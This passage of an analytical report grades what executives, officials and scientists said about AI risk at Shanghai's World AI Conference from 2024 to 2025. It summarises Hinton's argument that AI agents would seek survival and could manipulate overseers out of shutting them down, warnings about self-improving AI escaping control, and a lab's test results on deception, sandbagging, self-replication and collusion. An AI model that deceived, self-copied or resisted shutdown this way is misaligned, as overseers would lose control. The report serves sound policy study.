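Accounts differ on the figures given by Yan Junjie, founder of MiniMax. Caixin reported him as saying that Chinese models had an average error rate above 60 per cent, almost twice that of GPT-4, and needed to reduce it to about 3 per cent. According to the municipal government's account, he said GPT-4 answered correctly 60 to 70 per cent of the time and Chinese models close to 60 per cent.

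The two accounts roughly agree about GPT-4, since an error rate a little over 30 per cent means an accuracy just under 70 per cent. They disagree sharply about the Chinese models. Caixin's figure implies that fewer than 40 per cent of their answers were right, while the other account puts the share near 60 per cent. Someone may have confused errors with correct answers, which is easy to do with a number near the middle of the scale. That mistake would make the Chinese models seem much further behind the Americans than they were.

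In either version, Yan was talking about quality. He wanted fewer mistakes because users expected fewer, and he predicted that only about five models would survive worldwide. Dowson Tong of Tencent received a generous 2 for a similar remark in 2023 about errors, so Yan also gets a 2.

There is a better case for giving a 2 to He Zhengyu, chief technology officer of Ant Group. He proposed linking language models to knowledge graphs, which are structured stores of checked facts, to reduce hallucinations, the false statements that models present as true. Caixin's summary connects this to finance and health care, where such errors can cause financial loss or more serious harm.

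### The other large companies

Reports of what the remaining executives said contain many product claims and no warnings. Ant's chairman and chief executive, Eric Jing, said general models were kept out of serious industrial work because they lacked specialist knowledge, could not handle complex decisions, and could hold a conversation but not collaborate. Wenhui Daily reported that he then turned to Ant's specialised agents, but it reported no discussion of what happens when a hospital relies on a general model despite these limits.

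Zhang Ping'an, who runs Huawei's cloud business, talked about a danger to Chinese industry. According to Sun (2024), in *The Development of AI Chips Should Not Rely Solely on Advanced Processes*, he told the audience to assume that China's computing power would stay limited and said it was wrong to depend on having the most advanced chips. Huawei's answer was to move work from individual devices to large data centres. He gave the example of a steel mill where Huawei's model could add more than 90 million yuan (about 12 million dollars) a year in revenue. This approach could be called making AI "controllable" in the sense of securing its supply.

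Jiang Jie, a Tencent vice-president, expected general models to become infrastructure "like water, electricity and networks", according to China Daily's *Multimodal LLMs pursuing AGI now* (2024). Wu Yunsheng of Tencent's cloud business said building a model was only the start and the aim was to use it to create value in industry.

The executives who mentioned AGI described it as a goal they hoped to reach. Xu Peng, a vice-president of Ant, called models that handle text, sound and images together the "right path" to it. Jiang Daxin, founder of the start-up StepFun, said the way to reach it was through "trillion parameters" (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and "multi-modal fusion", and promised to keep making models bigger and stronger, according to Pandaily's *StepFun Releases Three Large Models of the Step Series*. Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu AI, said that large models let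 machines think and should become more like people. He had spoken about his company's safety commitments at a conference in Beijing weeks earlier, according to Concordia AI, but none of that appears in the reports from Shanghai.

No serving Alibaba executive is on record. Wang Jian, who founded the company's cloud business, argued that new sources of energy or better ways of using it might solve the shortage of computing power. By then he directed Zhejiang Lab, a state-backed research institute, so he counts as a laboratory head rather than a company executive.

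The organisers counted 1,300 leading figures at the conference, according to Barchart's *Closure Ceremony of WAIC 2024* (2024). The table covers 14 Chinese executives whose remarks about AI appear in the available reports.

| Executive | Session | Reported subject | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Li, Baidu | Industrial main forum | Applications instead of models; agents | None reported |
| Eric Jing, Ant | Probably industrial main forum | Specialised agents | None reported |
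| Zhang Ping'an, Huawei Cloud | Probably industrial main forum | Limited chips; cloud computing | None reported |
| Zhang Peng, Zhipu AI | Probably industrial main forum | Models that think more like people | None reported |
| Xu Li, SenseTime | Opening day, session not named | Models as mere data memory | None reported |
| Yan Junjie, MiniMax | Opening day, session not named | Error rates | 2, generously |
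| He Zhengyu, Ant | Not named | Reducing hallucinations | 2 |
| Xu Peng, Ant | Not named | The path to AGI | None reported |
| Jiang Jie, Tencent | Not named | Models as infrastructure | None reported |
| Wu Yunsheng, Tencent | Not named | Industrial value | None reported |
| Jiang Daxin, StepFun | Not named | Bigger models on the way to AGI | None reported |
| Hu Shiwei, 4Paradigm | Not named | Industry models; catching bank fraud | None reported |
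| Cui Dayong, T3 Mobility | Not named | Commercial robotaxis by 2027 | None reported |
| Zhang Wang, SenseTime | Not named | AI ethics and governance | 1 |

### The executive whose job was ethics

Zhang Wang, a vice-president of SenseTime and chair of its AI ethics and governance committee, was the only Chinese executive in these reports who spoke mainly about governance. China Daily quotes Zhang Wang comparing governance to "the steering wheel and brakes of a vehicle" because it could guide research in the right direction and stop innovation in time when it went the wrong way.

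In the quotation, "AI innovation", meaning research and products, could go the wrong way, but there is no mention of an accident or victim. A generous reader might still take the reference to brakes as a hint of loss of control. Zhang Wang added that governance should adapt to technological innovation. Putting innovation first is what one would expect from a company that sells the technology.

*Global AI Governance Takes Center Stage at 2024 WAIC* (Gong, 2024) reported the same executive's idea of "balanced development", combining safe and controllable technology, a people-centred approach and sustainability. This is a general assurance and scores a 1. The score is low for the one speaker with a professional reason to discuss risk, but a head of ethics who described disasters would be drawing attention to the dangers of the employer's own products.

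In January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang also compared AI safety measures to the brakes on a car, in a Davos speech that Concordia AI summarised. The comparison is too common for us to conclude that he borrowed it from SenseTime. Still, the SenseTime executive used it in public six months before he did, whereas under the permission explanation we would expect the vice-premier to have used it first.

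### Did anyone take up the Declaration's language?

Among the executives, Zhang Wang came closest to the wording of the Declaration, which has counterparts for "safe", "controllable" and "people-centred". But these phrases were standard long before the Declaration, and industry figures had used the first two at WAIC 2023. None of the 14 executives is on record mentioning the Declaration, or the terrorists, hackers and propagandists in its safety section.

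Companies came closer to those subjects in their products and publications. Ant exhibited tools to detect faked videos, cloned voices and altered documents, and its press release, in Finextra's *Ant Group updates AI assistants* (2024), mentioned the risks of "the abuse of AI technology". On 5 July, Ant, Tsinghua University and other institutions released a white paper on the security of large models. Its framework covered security, reliability and controllability, according to AntTech's *2024 Large Model Security Practice Whitepaper Unveiled at the World AI Conference* (2024). This nearly matches the premier's formula from the day before, although the white paper must have been finished by then. Like Ant's 2023 exhibit, neither item gets a grade.

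Foreign businesspeople differed in how strongly they spoke about risk. Ghazi of Synopsys said that the pace of innovation had to be balanced with responsibility, which scores a 1. Gary Marcus, an American scientist and entrepreneur, was far sharper in a video address. According to Wenhui Daily, he wanted action on AI risk to be as urgent as action on climate change, and he wanted independent experts to test AI systems before wide release, as happens with aircraft. He warned that an invented fact could cause a huge crisis if it entered international politics or military affairs. Marcus, like Musk in 2023, was the boldest speaker from the business side, and both were foreigners who were not trying to sell the audience a language model.

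Selective press coverage is a weaker explanation for the Chinese executives' silence in 2024 than in 2023, since governance was now the official theme. On 7 July, Wenhui Daily's closing review contrasted an industry absorbed in making its technology useful with the growing number of people outside the industry who saw the safety risks. The reporters repeated a complaint by Zhou Bowen, head of the Shanghai AI Lab, that less than 1 per cent of computing power went to safety, and they blamed commercial interest for the imbalance.

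That criticism suggests that executives had a reason to stay silent that had little to do with censorship. In 2024 the warnings came largely from scientists, including those at a separate safety forum on 5 July, and some of them held companies responsible. A company head who joined in would have been supporting a case against his own industry in front of customers and regulators. Companies were also in a price war that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had started in May, and Baidu announced further cuts during the conference. Agreements at the event totaled more than 40 billion yuan, about 5.5 billion dollars.

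The highest grade for a Chinese executive was therefore 2 in both 2023 and 2024. This is evidence against any quick effect of the premier's presence, but much weaker evidence against an effect of the Declaration. Chen Jining presented the Declaration on the morning of 4 July and Robin Li spoke that evening, too soon for new official wording to have changed many speeches. But the Global AI Governance Initiative had been public for nearly nine months, so an executive who wanted official backing for a statement about risk already had it.

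## What did executives say in 2025, beside Geoffrey Hinton and the Action Plan?

By the time the 2025 conference opened on 26 July, company heads had had a year to consider the Shanghai Declaration, so a lack of time could no longer explain their silence about its warnings. They also had much bolder examples to follow on the opening day, when Premier Li Qiang said that people should control AI and Geoffrey Hinton warned that it might take control from them. Two Chinese chief executives spoke at the main forum, and their companies published English transcripts, so the comparison for 2025 relies less on what reporters chose to print.

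### The premier on human control

Li said that AI "should be harnessed and controlled by humanity" however the technology evolves, according to the newsletter Geopolitechs' (2025) translation of the official summary. This is clearer than the stock formula he used in 2024, "safe, reliable, and controllable", because it specifies who should be in control and can't refer to a secure supply of chips. But the summary doesn't describe how people might lose that control, so the remark scores a 1 on the risk scale.

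Most of the speech was about growth and access. Li wanted countries to share existing AI more widely, research it together and agree on common rules. He warned that monopolies and export controls could limit AI to "a few countries and a few enterprises", according to Dawn's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security* (2025). He also named the shortage of chips as a bottleneck. President Trump had published a plan days earlier that promised to remove "onerous regulation" of AI in the United States, so Li's call for shared rules also presented China as the more cooperative power.

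Concordia AI judged the premier's main messages very similar to those of 2024 and found little new about safety in the official summary. That seems right about policy, but a chief executive who wanted to say that AI must never escape human control could now quote the premier's remarks at the same conference in support.

Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its tentative headquarters. Official media said its goals were to increase cooperation on innovation, narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, and coordinate governance. At a meeting with more than 30 countries and international organisations, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu invited governments to help design it, but nobody announced a timetable. China founded the organisation a year later with 29 signatory countries, according to Taiwan's public broadcaster, PTS (2026).

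### What the Action Plan added

The conference released the Global AI Governance Action Plan on the same day. The first seven of its 13 points cover opportunities, innovation, industry, infrastructure, open source, data and energy. The other six cover standards, public services, safety, the United Nations, help for developing countries, and cooperation among companies, researchers and governments.

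Point 10 is the main safety section, but five other points contain safety proposals. The table is based on the English text of the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025).

| Point | Safety proposal | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 5. Open ecosystem | Compliance system and technical safety guidelines for open-source communities | Whether some models are too dangerous to publish |
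| 8. Standards | Faster work on standards for security, industry and ethics | Any deadline |
| 9. Public services | Regular safety assessments of AI in fields such as health care | Who assesses, and what counts as failure |
| 10. AI safety | Risk assessments, emergency response, shared information on threats, traceable services, more research | Who receives a report and who responds |
| 12. Developing countries | Platforms on which countries recognise one another's safety assessments | Which tests would qualify |
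| 13. Cooperation | Companies from different countries work together on ethics and safety | Any duty to take part |

The 2024 Declaration already promised traceable technology and testing based on level of risk. The Plan goes further on procedure. Sharing information about threats, for instance, could let a developer in one country learn of a dangerous flaw that someone in another country had found. Mutual recognition of safety tests could spare companies from repeating them in every market.

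The Plan is vaguer about the dangers of AI than the previous year's Declaration. It refers to "unprecedented risks and challenges" and to "misuse and abuse", but it leaves out the Declaration's references to terrorists, criminal groups and disinformation. It also leaves out the Declaration's phrase about human decision-making and supervision, and it doesn't mention weapons, AGI or loss of control. Its clearest examples of harm are biased algorithms and leaked personal data, so it scores a 2, like the Declaration.

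The Plan's force is uncertain. Concordia AI points out that it was issued under the conference's name rather than directly by the central government, and that no government body has publicly taken responsibility for implementing it. *A new paradigm* (Liu, 2025), a commentary on China Daily's website, described it as "jointly initiated by China and global partners", but the published text doesn't list any partners. In July 2026, by contrast, government departments including the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, jointly issued an action plan on international AI cooperation, according to the Shanghai Municipal People's Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

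The 2025 Plan created no new obligation for Chinese companies, and an executive could safely have ignored it. But it made testing, emergency planning and safety research respectable topics at this conference, so a company head could have endorsed one of them with very little risk.

### Hinton's argument, step by step

Hinton arrived in China on 22 July for his first visit. Two days later he met Chen Jining, Shanghai's Party secretary and a member of the Politburo, the group of 24 officials near the top of the Communist Party. During the conference he also met Long Teng, a vice-minister of science and technology. According to Concordia AI's summary of the official accounts, Hinton told Long that AI "must remain under human control".

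His keynote on 26 July was much more detailed. Geopolitechs published a transcript, garbled in places, from which the argument can still be followed.

Hinton began with a small language model he built in 1985, which gave each word a set of features and used the features of earlier words to predict the next one. He described today's large language models as its descendants, with more input words and more layers of artificial neurons. He said people and models both understand a sentence by adjusting the meanings of its words until they fit together, like Lego bricks that can change shape. This matters because a system that merely repeated text would be a less convincing rival to human intelligence. Yann LeCun had told the 2023 conference nearly the opposite, that models trained only on text don't understand the physical world.

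Hinton then compared computers with brains. A digital model is separate from the machine that runs it, so engineers can destroy the hardware and run the same model elsewhere. This requires every machine to behave identically, which takes a lot of power. A brain needs only about 30 watts, but its connections suit its own neurons, so nobody can copy them into another brain.

People therefore have to pass on knowledge slowly, mostly through language. Hinton estimated that a sentence carries about 100 bits of information. Identical copies of a digital model can share knowledge much faster. Each copy can learn from different experiences and adjust its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. The copies then average their weights, so each gains something from what the others have seen. Hinton thought the advantage would be even greater for agents acting in the real world, since thousands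 of them could learn in parallel.

A very capable machine might still do only what people asked, so Hinton's case for danger also depends on his claim that AI agents would want to survive and to achieve the goals people gave them. Jin and Qian (2025) also quote this line in *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*. Most tasks are easier for an agent if nobody switches it off and it has more control over its surroundings. An agent that can break a task into smaller goals could therefore seek both without anyone having programmed it to desire power.

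Hinton didn't think an off switch would solve the problem, because a much more intelligent system could talk the people in charge out of using it, as an adult can persuade a three-year-old. TMTPost's *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Raises Alarm on AI Takeover Risks at WAIC* quotes him saying that such systems "can easily manipulate the people who use them".

Hinton compared humanity to someone who keeps a tiger cub as a pet. The owner can get rid of the cub or make sure it never wants to kill anyone when it grows up. Hinton ruled out getting rid of AI, because it is too useful in medicine, education and industry, and because other countries would keep it if one gave it up. The remaining option was to train AI to be benevolent.

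Hinton therefore suggested an international community of AI safety institutes to study how to make highly intelligent systems benevolent. Each country could do the research on its own models and share the results without revealing how to make a model smarter. He said countries will struggle to cooperate on cyberattacks, lethal weapons and disinformation because their interests conflict. But no government wants machines to take over from people, he said, and one that learned how to prevent it would probably tell the others.

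The weakest part of this plan is its assumption that making AI benevolent is a separate problem from making it intelligent. If the two overlap, a government that shares its safety methods may also help a rival build stronger models, so it has a reason to keep them secret. Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Lab raised a related doubt when he interviewed Hinton that afternoon. He said a method that keeps today's models benevolent might fail for more intelligent ones, just as Newton's laws fail near the speed of light. Hinton agreed that the techniques would probably have to change as systems became smarter, and said nobody yet knew the answer.

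Hinton's speech clearly rates a 4. China Electronics News, a trade newspaper, reported his warning that AGI might go out of control and bring disaster, and used the Chinese term for loss of control. By 2025 the subject was evidently acceptable on the main stage and in at least part of the Chinese press.

Hinton's distinction between kinds of risk may also help explain official tolerance. Speakers can warn about machines taking over without accusing any government, whereas a warning about weapons or disinformation can sound like an accusation against a particular state.

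### Zheng Nanning and Yan Junjie on AI that improves AI

Zheng Nanning's speech is in some ways better evidence than Geoffrey Hinton's of what the main forum allowed, because a foreign Nobel laureate can say things that a Chinese speaker might avoid. Zheng, an academician and former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, had briefed the Politburo on AI in April. Concordia AI found no earlier public remarks by him about the safety of the most advanced AI.

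Most of Zheng's talk was about "intent-driven" AI, by which he meant systems that understand goals, make plans, grasp cause and effect, and work with other agents. One slide dealt with safety and governance. He argued that AI was already showing some capacity to improve itself, and that once it controlled its own training it would develop faster and could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". He added that a company or country might gain a temporary advantage by deploying AI quickly, but would probably find it harder to explain and supervise what its systems were doing.

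This also scores a 4. It was a single slide, but it described a mechanism, and Zheng included companies among those whose haste made things worse. He counts as a professor here, so the score doesn't change the executives' record.

Yan Junjie of MiniMax presented a similar process as good news. He spoke directly after Hinton, according to NetEase's *WAIC 2025*, a user-posted article by a data-industry outlet. In MiniMax's (2025) English text of the speech, he opened with a friendly reference to Hinton's early work, which was under way when Yan was a doctoral student, but did not respond to Hinton's warning.

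Yan said that people face natural limits on how fast they can learn or work, while AI does not. He said MiniMax's models were helping the company "build even better models in return", with AI supporting or generating over 70 per cent of its code and 90 per cent of its data analysis. A year earlier, people had to label much of the training data by hand. Models could now do the simpler labelling, while people supervised and taught the models how to reason. Yan was also pleased with reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for succeeding in a setting such as a game or a programming tool. He concluded that the ceiling was "nowhere in sight".

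The two descriptions are compatible, because MiniMax's staff still chose the goals and supervised the work, whereas Zheng was worried about a later stage, when AI runs its own training. The 70 per cent figure doesn't show how close the company was to that stage, because "supported or generated" could cover anything from a suggested line to a whole program. *Shanghai Kicks Off 2025 WAIC, Spotlighting Innovation, Ethics, and International Collaboration* (Zhang, 2025) dropped the word "supported" and reported that AI generated 70 per cent of the code, which makes the automation sound more complete than Yan's company claimed.

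But Yan was describing the early stages of what worried Zheng, and in the company's text he does not say where MiniMax would stop or what its engineers would always check. He did mention "alignment", which safety researchers use to mean making AI pursue the goals people intend. Yan used it to explain why companies' products would differ, since some train their models for reliability and others for imagination or emotional intelligence.

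MiniMax's CEO was confident about AGI. In the company's text, he says that it "will become a reality" and sets one condition, that it must then "serve the many, not the few". TMTPost's *AI Will Become More Accessible, and AGI Is Inevitable, Says MiniMax CEO* (2025) has a stronger version, in which AGI is "bound to be achieved". Neither version gives a date or a warning.

MiniMax calls its text a full transcript, but companies can cut awkward sentences when they translate or edit a speech. News reports provide a partial check. TechNode, drawing on the Chinese news site The Paper, reported Yan's points about falling costs, reinforcement learning, open models and competition, which all match the company's version. TMTPost, NetEase and Zhang reported no warning from him either. Yan therefore gets a 0, though an independent Chinese transcript or a recording could change that score.

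In 2024 he received a generous 2 for talking about error rates. A year later he talked more about AGI and less about what was wrong with his models. Two speeches are too few to show a trend, but the change is the opposite of what the permission explanation predicts.

### Xu Li's simulated roads

Xu Li of SenseTime also spoke at the main forum, about where AI will find more to learn from. The company published the speech as *A Decade of AI Evolution*.

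Xu said image recognition had advanced thanks to people who labelled pictures. Labelling the 14 million images behind a 2012 breakthrough by Hinton's team would have taken one person about ten years. Language models learn from far more human work. Writing the text used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, would have taken one person about 100,000 years. Xu expected the supply of such text to run out by 2027 or 2028, after which AI would have to learn by interacting with the physical world.

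He illustrated this with a 1963 experiment in which two kittens, joined by a rod, saw the same surroundings. The kitten that could move about learned much faster than the one that could only watch. Robots and self-driving cars need the same kind of active practice, but getting it on real roads is slow and dangerous. To address this, SenseTime launched KaiWu that day, a model that turns a written description into realistic driving videos from seven camera angles.

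Xu's speech mentions one real danger, which is that automated cars may crash. He described the "cut-in", when one car pushes into another's lane, and said that an automated car that is too timid wastes time while one that is too aggressive is more likely to crash. He also showed faulty videos from existing models, including one in which a car drives over the roof of another. A system trained on such scenes could presumably learn the wrong behavior. The crash risk rates a 2 as a present harm, which is generous because Xu raised it to show why customers needed his product.

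In the same speech, Xu praised KaiWu's "controllable" scenes. The word is ambiguous, but here it means only that the user can change the weather, the light or the number of cars.

Like Yan, Xu treated self-improvement as an opportunity. He said that current models "can already carry out recursive self-learning to some degree" and called further progress towards self-learning "well worth pursuing". "Recursive" here means that a model's output helps train that model. Xu seems to have mainly meant producing new training data, which is narrower than an AI redesigning itself. Even so, two company heads and a senior scientist used the main forum to discuss AI that contributes to its own progress, and only the scientist connected it with a loss of control.

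### Executives at other sessions

NetEase's article also covers Yang Jie, chairman of the state-owned telecoms company China Mobile, and Wang Xingxing, founder of the robot maker Unitree. Yang compared AI to steam power and said his company would pursue AGI and "autonomous AI", among other things. Wang said that AI now wrote much of his code and that its success rate at programming had passed 90 per cent in the first half of the year. The article reports no concern about risk from either of them, but it is only a loose summary.

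On 27 July the city's foreign affairs office hosted a round table organised by China Daily. The Shanghai Municipal People's Government's *AI visionaries converge in Shanghai to chart the future of innovation* (2025) reports that the speakers discussed "tech for good" and Shanghai's role in AI governance. The published quotations are optimistic, although these topics gave the speakers a natural opportunity to mention danger. Wang Lei, chairman of Wenge Tech, praised the Chinese company DeepSeek for publishing its model. Jeff Shi, who runs SenseTime's Asia-Pacific business, looked forward to sharing what the company had learned with more customers.

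At the close of the conference, officials and executives also described AI as an important driver of growth, according to China Daily's *Nation's AI industry hailed as economic growth driver* (2025).

| Executive | Session | Reported subject | View of AGI | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan Junjie, MiniMax | Main forum | Cheaper AI; models that help build models | "Will become a reality" | 0 |
| Xu Li, SenseTime | Main forum | New sources of training data; simulated driving | No forecast | 2, generously |
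| Yang Jie, China Mobile | Not named | AI in industry | A company goal | None reported |
| Wang Xingxing, Unitree | Not named | AI-written code; robots | None reported | None reported |
| Wang Lei, Wenge Tech | City round table | Open models | None reported | None reported |
| Jeff Shi, SenseTime | City round table | Adoption by businesses | None reported | None reported |

The table contains no remarks by executives of Zhipu, or of Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei, Ant Group and StepFun, which Yuan lists among the companies due to take part. Their absence should not count as silence, because around the time of the conference StepFun's co-founder Zhu Yibo, for example, signed the Shanghai Consensus, a statement by scientists and others about AI that deceives people and escapes their control. Chinese companies also updated their AI safety commitments at the safety plenary, but those commitments are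 separate from anything their heads said on stage.

A few sharp remarks by these absent executives could change the result for 2025. The evidence is strongest for the main forum, where full texts are available for both Yan and Xu.

### The business speaker who did discuss control

A foreigner again went further than the Chinese company heads. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who by then ran the American rocket company Relativity Space, said that China and the United States should make sure people keep control of AI. He was speaking at the main forum with Harry Shum, a former Microsoft executive who chairs the council of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology.

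Schmidt gave examples of AI behaviour that should bring governments into talks, such as trying to obtain weapons, self-copying or learning without permission. He also cited research in which models lied and cheated after slight prompting. This scores a 4. According to NetEase, he added that people can bypass the safeguards of open models more easily than those of closed ones. The premier had promoted open source that same day, and China's leading models were mostly open, so Schmidt was willing to point out a drawback of his hosts' policy.

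Like Musk in 2023 and Gary Marcus in 2024, Schmidt was not at WAIC to sell a language model. Yan and Xu both had models to promote, and Xu launched one during his speech. It is hard to separate the effect of nationality from that of commercial interest, because the 2025 evidence includes no clear example of a Chinese executive from outside the industry or a foreign one with a chatbot to sell in China.

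### Sharing AI was the easier official theme

Chinese business speakers did voice one of Premier Li's concerns, that AI might be left to a few countries and companies. Yan wanted AGI to serve the many and argued that open models, teams of specialised models and companies' differing aims would prevent a monopoly. Wang Lei said DeepSeek's decision to publish its model had helped democratise AI. Zhu Guangxiang, a Baidu product manager whom this report does not count as an executive, told the round table that AI should not be "a game for a few".

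The executives may not have taken any of this from Li. MiniMax had used its slogan, "Intelligence with Everyone", since its founding, and a smaller company has a commercial reason to say that giants will not own the market. Official language matched the companies' commercial interests on these points, but not on human control. A chief executive who raised that subject would have had to explain how the company's own product might escape human control.

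Yan and Xu probably didn't avoid the subject because it was banned, since the premier had endorsed human control and Zheng had explained at the main forum how people might lose it. Without going as far as Hinton, each could have included a sentence about testing models before letting them help train their successors. That would have fitted both speeches and the Action Plan. Their advisers may have thought even this was unwise on such a prominent stage, but the simpler explanation is that both men had come to talk about how much their models were improving.

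## Who discussed severe risk at the conference, if not company heads?

Scientists and the heads of state-backed institutes described severe risks at WAIC in 2024 and 2025, some at the highest-ranked sessions. Andrew Yao, a Chinese computer scientist who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, spoke at the plenary on 4 July 2024, the morning Premier Li Qiang opened the conference. According to Xinmin Evening News, he said AI brought three kinds of risk: a much larger version of the internet's existing problems with data, social upheaval from lost jobs, and a threat to human survival. He said scientists worried more about the first and the third.

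The report does not explain how AI might threaten survival, so the remark gets a cautious 3 on the risk scale. That is still higher than any Chinese executive's grade at WAIC from 2023 to 2025. Raj Reddy, another Turing laureate on the panel, instead wanted researchers to concentrate on productivity, which he thought could rise at least tenfold.

### Zhou Bowen's 45-degree law

Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Lab, used the same plenary to present what he called the "45-degree law". He showed a graph with AI's capability on the horizontal axis and its safety on the vertical. He said capability was growing exponentially, while safety work was scattered and usually came after engineers had finished a model. His examples of this work included guardrails and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults. He called the result lame, unbalanced development.

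Under the law, safety should rise in step with capability, along a 45-degree line. Wang Yingchun, also of the Shanghai AI Lab, described the ratio a day later as about 1:1. Zhou allowed for short-term swings but said development should not stay below the line for long. He said it should not stay above the line for long either, because that would hold back progress and industrial use. Because the law limits caution as well as speed, a company head could have endorsed it without calling for a slowdown, but none is on record doing so in 2024.

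The main weakness is that a 45-degree line only means something if both axes use comparable units, and safety has no agreed unit. Doubling the scale of the safety axis could move the same history of AI from below the line to above it.

*Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), a position paper that Zhou co-wrote that December, added two thresholds to the idea. "Red lines" mark catastrophic dangers, and the paper takes five from an earlier statement by scientists: AI that copies or improves itself, seeks power, helps to develop weapons, carries out cyberattacks or deceives people. A "yellow line" gives early warning, and a model that crosses it needs stricter testing. The thresholds make the idea easier to apply because testers don't have to measure a model's overall safety before checking, for example, whether it can copy itself.

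The paper also describes three layers of technical work. In the first, engineers train a model on examples of acceptable behaviour. In the second, they intervene in the model's workings or correct its output, and study the effect. In the third, the system considers what would have happened if it had acted differently. Zhou told the plenary that most work was still in the first layer. The third seems the least reassuring protection against loss of control, since a system that can deceive its overseers could also misreport its own reflections.

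Zhou spoke more guardedly about loss of control at the plenary than at a smaller forum the next day. Xinmin Evening News reported that at the plenary he mentioned it after data leaks, fake content, bias and unemployment, and as something that happens in science-fiction films. But he added that hundreds of scientists and public figures had compared AI risk to pandemics and nuclear war. At the forum on 5 July, according to Concordia AI, he warned of possible loss of control as the technology approaches "SuperAI". Some of this difference could reflect the two reporters' different interests, but it fits Samm Sacks's observation in 2026 that the smaller sessions went deeper.

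### Concordia AI's forum in 2024

The smaller session was Concordia AI's Frontier AI Safety and Governance Forum ("frontier" refers to the most capable AI models). Zhuang Mudi, deputy secretary-general of the Shanghai government, gave the opening remarks and cited the Bletchley Declaration, so the forum had some official support.

Zhang Ya-Qin, dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research, gave one of the most direct warnings. He named loss of control, misuse, the problems of AI in robots, and existential risk from AGI, which earns a 4. He also proposed five measures:

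- rules that vary with the level of risk
- ways to identify AI-generated content
- 10 per cent of AI research and development effort for safety and security
- clear red lines for building and using AI
- stronger international channels of communication

Ji Weidong, a professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, went further and supported devoting a third of research and development to safety and assurance. That year, Zhou complained that safety received less than 1 per cent of computing power. These figures measure different things, but either professor's proposal would probably have added a large cost for a company in a price war.

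Gao Wen, director of the state-backed Peng Cheng Laboratory, divided the risks of AGI into technical flaws, dangers that come with more advanced technology, and ethical problems from proper use and misuse. He wanted models whose workings people could understand, control over the values models learn, technical standards and international cooperation. Concordia AI's summary of his speech includes no specific disasters, so it is hard to tell whether he was discussing severe risk.

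Yang Yaodong of Peking University worried about AI that copies and improves itself. Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley, wanted early detection of agents that adopt dangerous subgoals, such as seeking power, while pursuing ordinary goals. The panel agreed that existing methods could not ensure a model's safety. Geoffrey Hinton made Song's point about power-seeking on the main stage a year later.

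Concordia AI's account names 26 speakers, not counting five moderators from Concordia's staff. None of the 26 ran a company that builds frontier models. Eleven worked at universities, eight at state-backed laboratories and research institutes, three at think tanks and two for governments. The other two were Irene Solaiman, head of global policy at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Chris Meserole, who ran the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large American developers.

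Among those who did, Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, came closest to being a company head. He gave his warning the day after Robin Li, who still ran Baidu, urged the industry to build more applications. Zhang no longer had a model to sell, which may have made it easier to talk about existential risk. But people who leave business for a university may have held different views all along, and Zhang had a long record on the subject. According to Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, in 2023 he helped found the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings among leading scientists. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists him as a signatory of its first three statements.

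Zhou is an equally useful comparison because the Shanghai AI Lab develops models too, so working on advanced AI evidently doesn't stop someone from warning about it. A state-backed lab presumably depends less than a company on customers' confidence, and a director who asks for more safety research is also asking for work the lab does.

### The safety plenary in 2025

CnAISDA held its safety plenary on the afternoon of 26 July 2025. CGTN's *Live* (2025) broadcast the session to the public. The speakers included the Turing laureates Hinton, Yao, Yoshua Bengio and David Patterson. Wu Wei, Shanghai's executive vice mayor, called for a global consensus on AI safety. Huo Fupeng, who directs a centre at the National Development and Reform Commission, praised the 45-degree law as a leading example of Chinese thinking on frontier safety.

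The most specific new warning came from Yu Xiaohui, who heads the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-affiliated think tank that tests AI systems and helps write standards. According to Concordia AI, Yu said people could misuse advanced AI in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and called AI's rapid development a "double-edged sword". The warning matters because CAICT advises policymakers and works with companies on safety.

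Yet CAICT's own report on the session did not mention the warning. *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework*, Secrss' repost of that report, says only that Yu took part in a discussion and led the release of updated safety commitments for companies. It says Yu presented the commitments with representatives of Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Lab and another state institute, and it names no company representative on stage. Concordia AI listed industry among the groups in the plenary, so an executive may have spoken there, but its account doesn't quote one.

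CnAISDA's membership probably influenced who spoke at its plenary. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) describes CnAISDA as a coalition of existing institutions, with Tsinghua as its hub. The seven leaders it names come from universities, research institutes and diplomacy, and none runs a company. CnAISDA had no budget or dedicated staff, and it concentrated on relations with other countries. The plenary may therefore have been partly a message to foreign guests, which would make it weaker evidence of what the Chinese government was telling companies.

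### The Shanghai AI Lab's tests

In their severe-risk framework, the Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI consider where a system operates, who or what poses the threat, and which abilities would make the harm possible. For a biological attack, these might be a public chatbot, a terrorist group, and the chatbot's ability to correct laboratory mistakes.

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applied this method to 18 models. Green-zone models are suitable for routine use with monitoring, and yellow-zone models need stronger safeguards. Red-zone models are too dangerous to keep developing or offering until the risk falls.

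| Risk area | What the testers looked for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Breaking into servers and turning software flaws into working attacks | All below the yellow line |
| Biological and chemical | Correcting laboratory procedures, hazardous knowledge, refusal of dangerous requests | Yellow zone possible for most |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Large changes in the opinions of people or other models | Most in the yellow zone |
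| Deception and scheming | Lying under pressure and deliberately doing badly in tests | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Secretly pursuing a different goal during development | All below the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Copying itself to other machines without supervision | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Collusion | Several agents working together to commit fraud | No zone |

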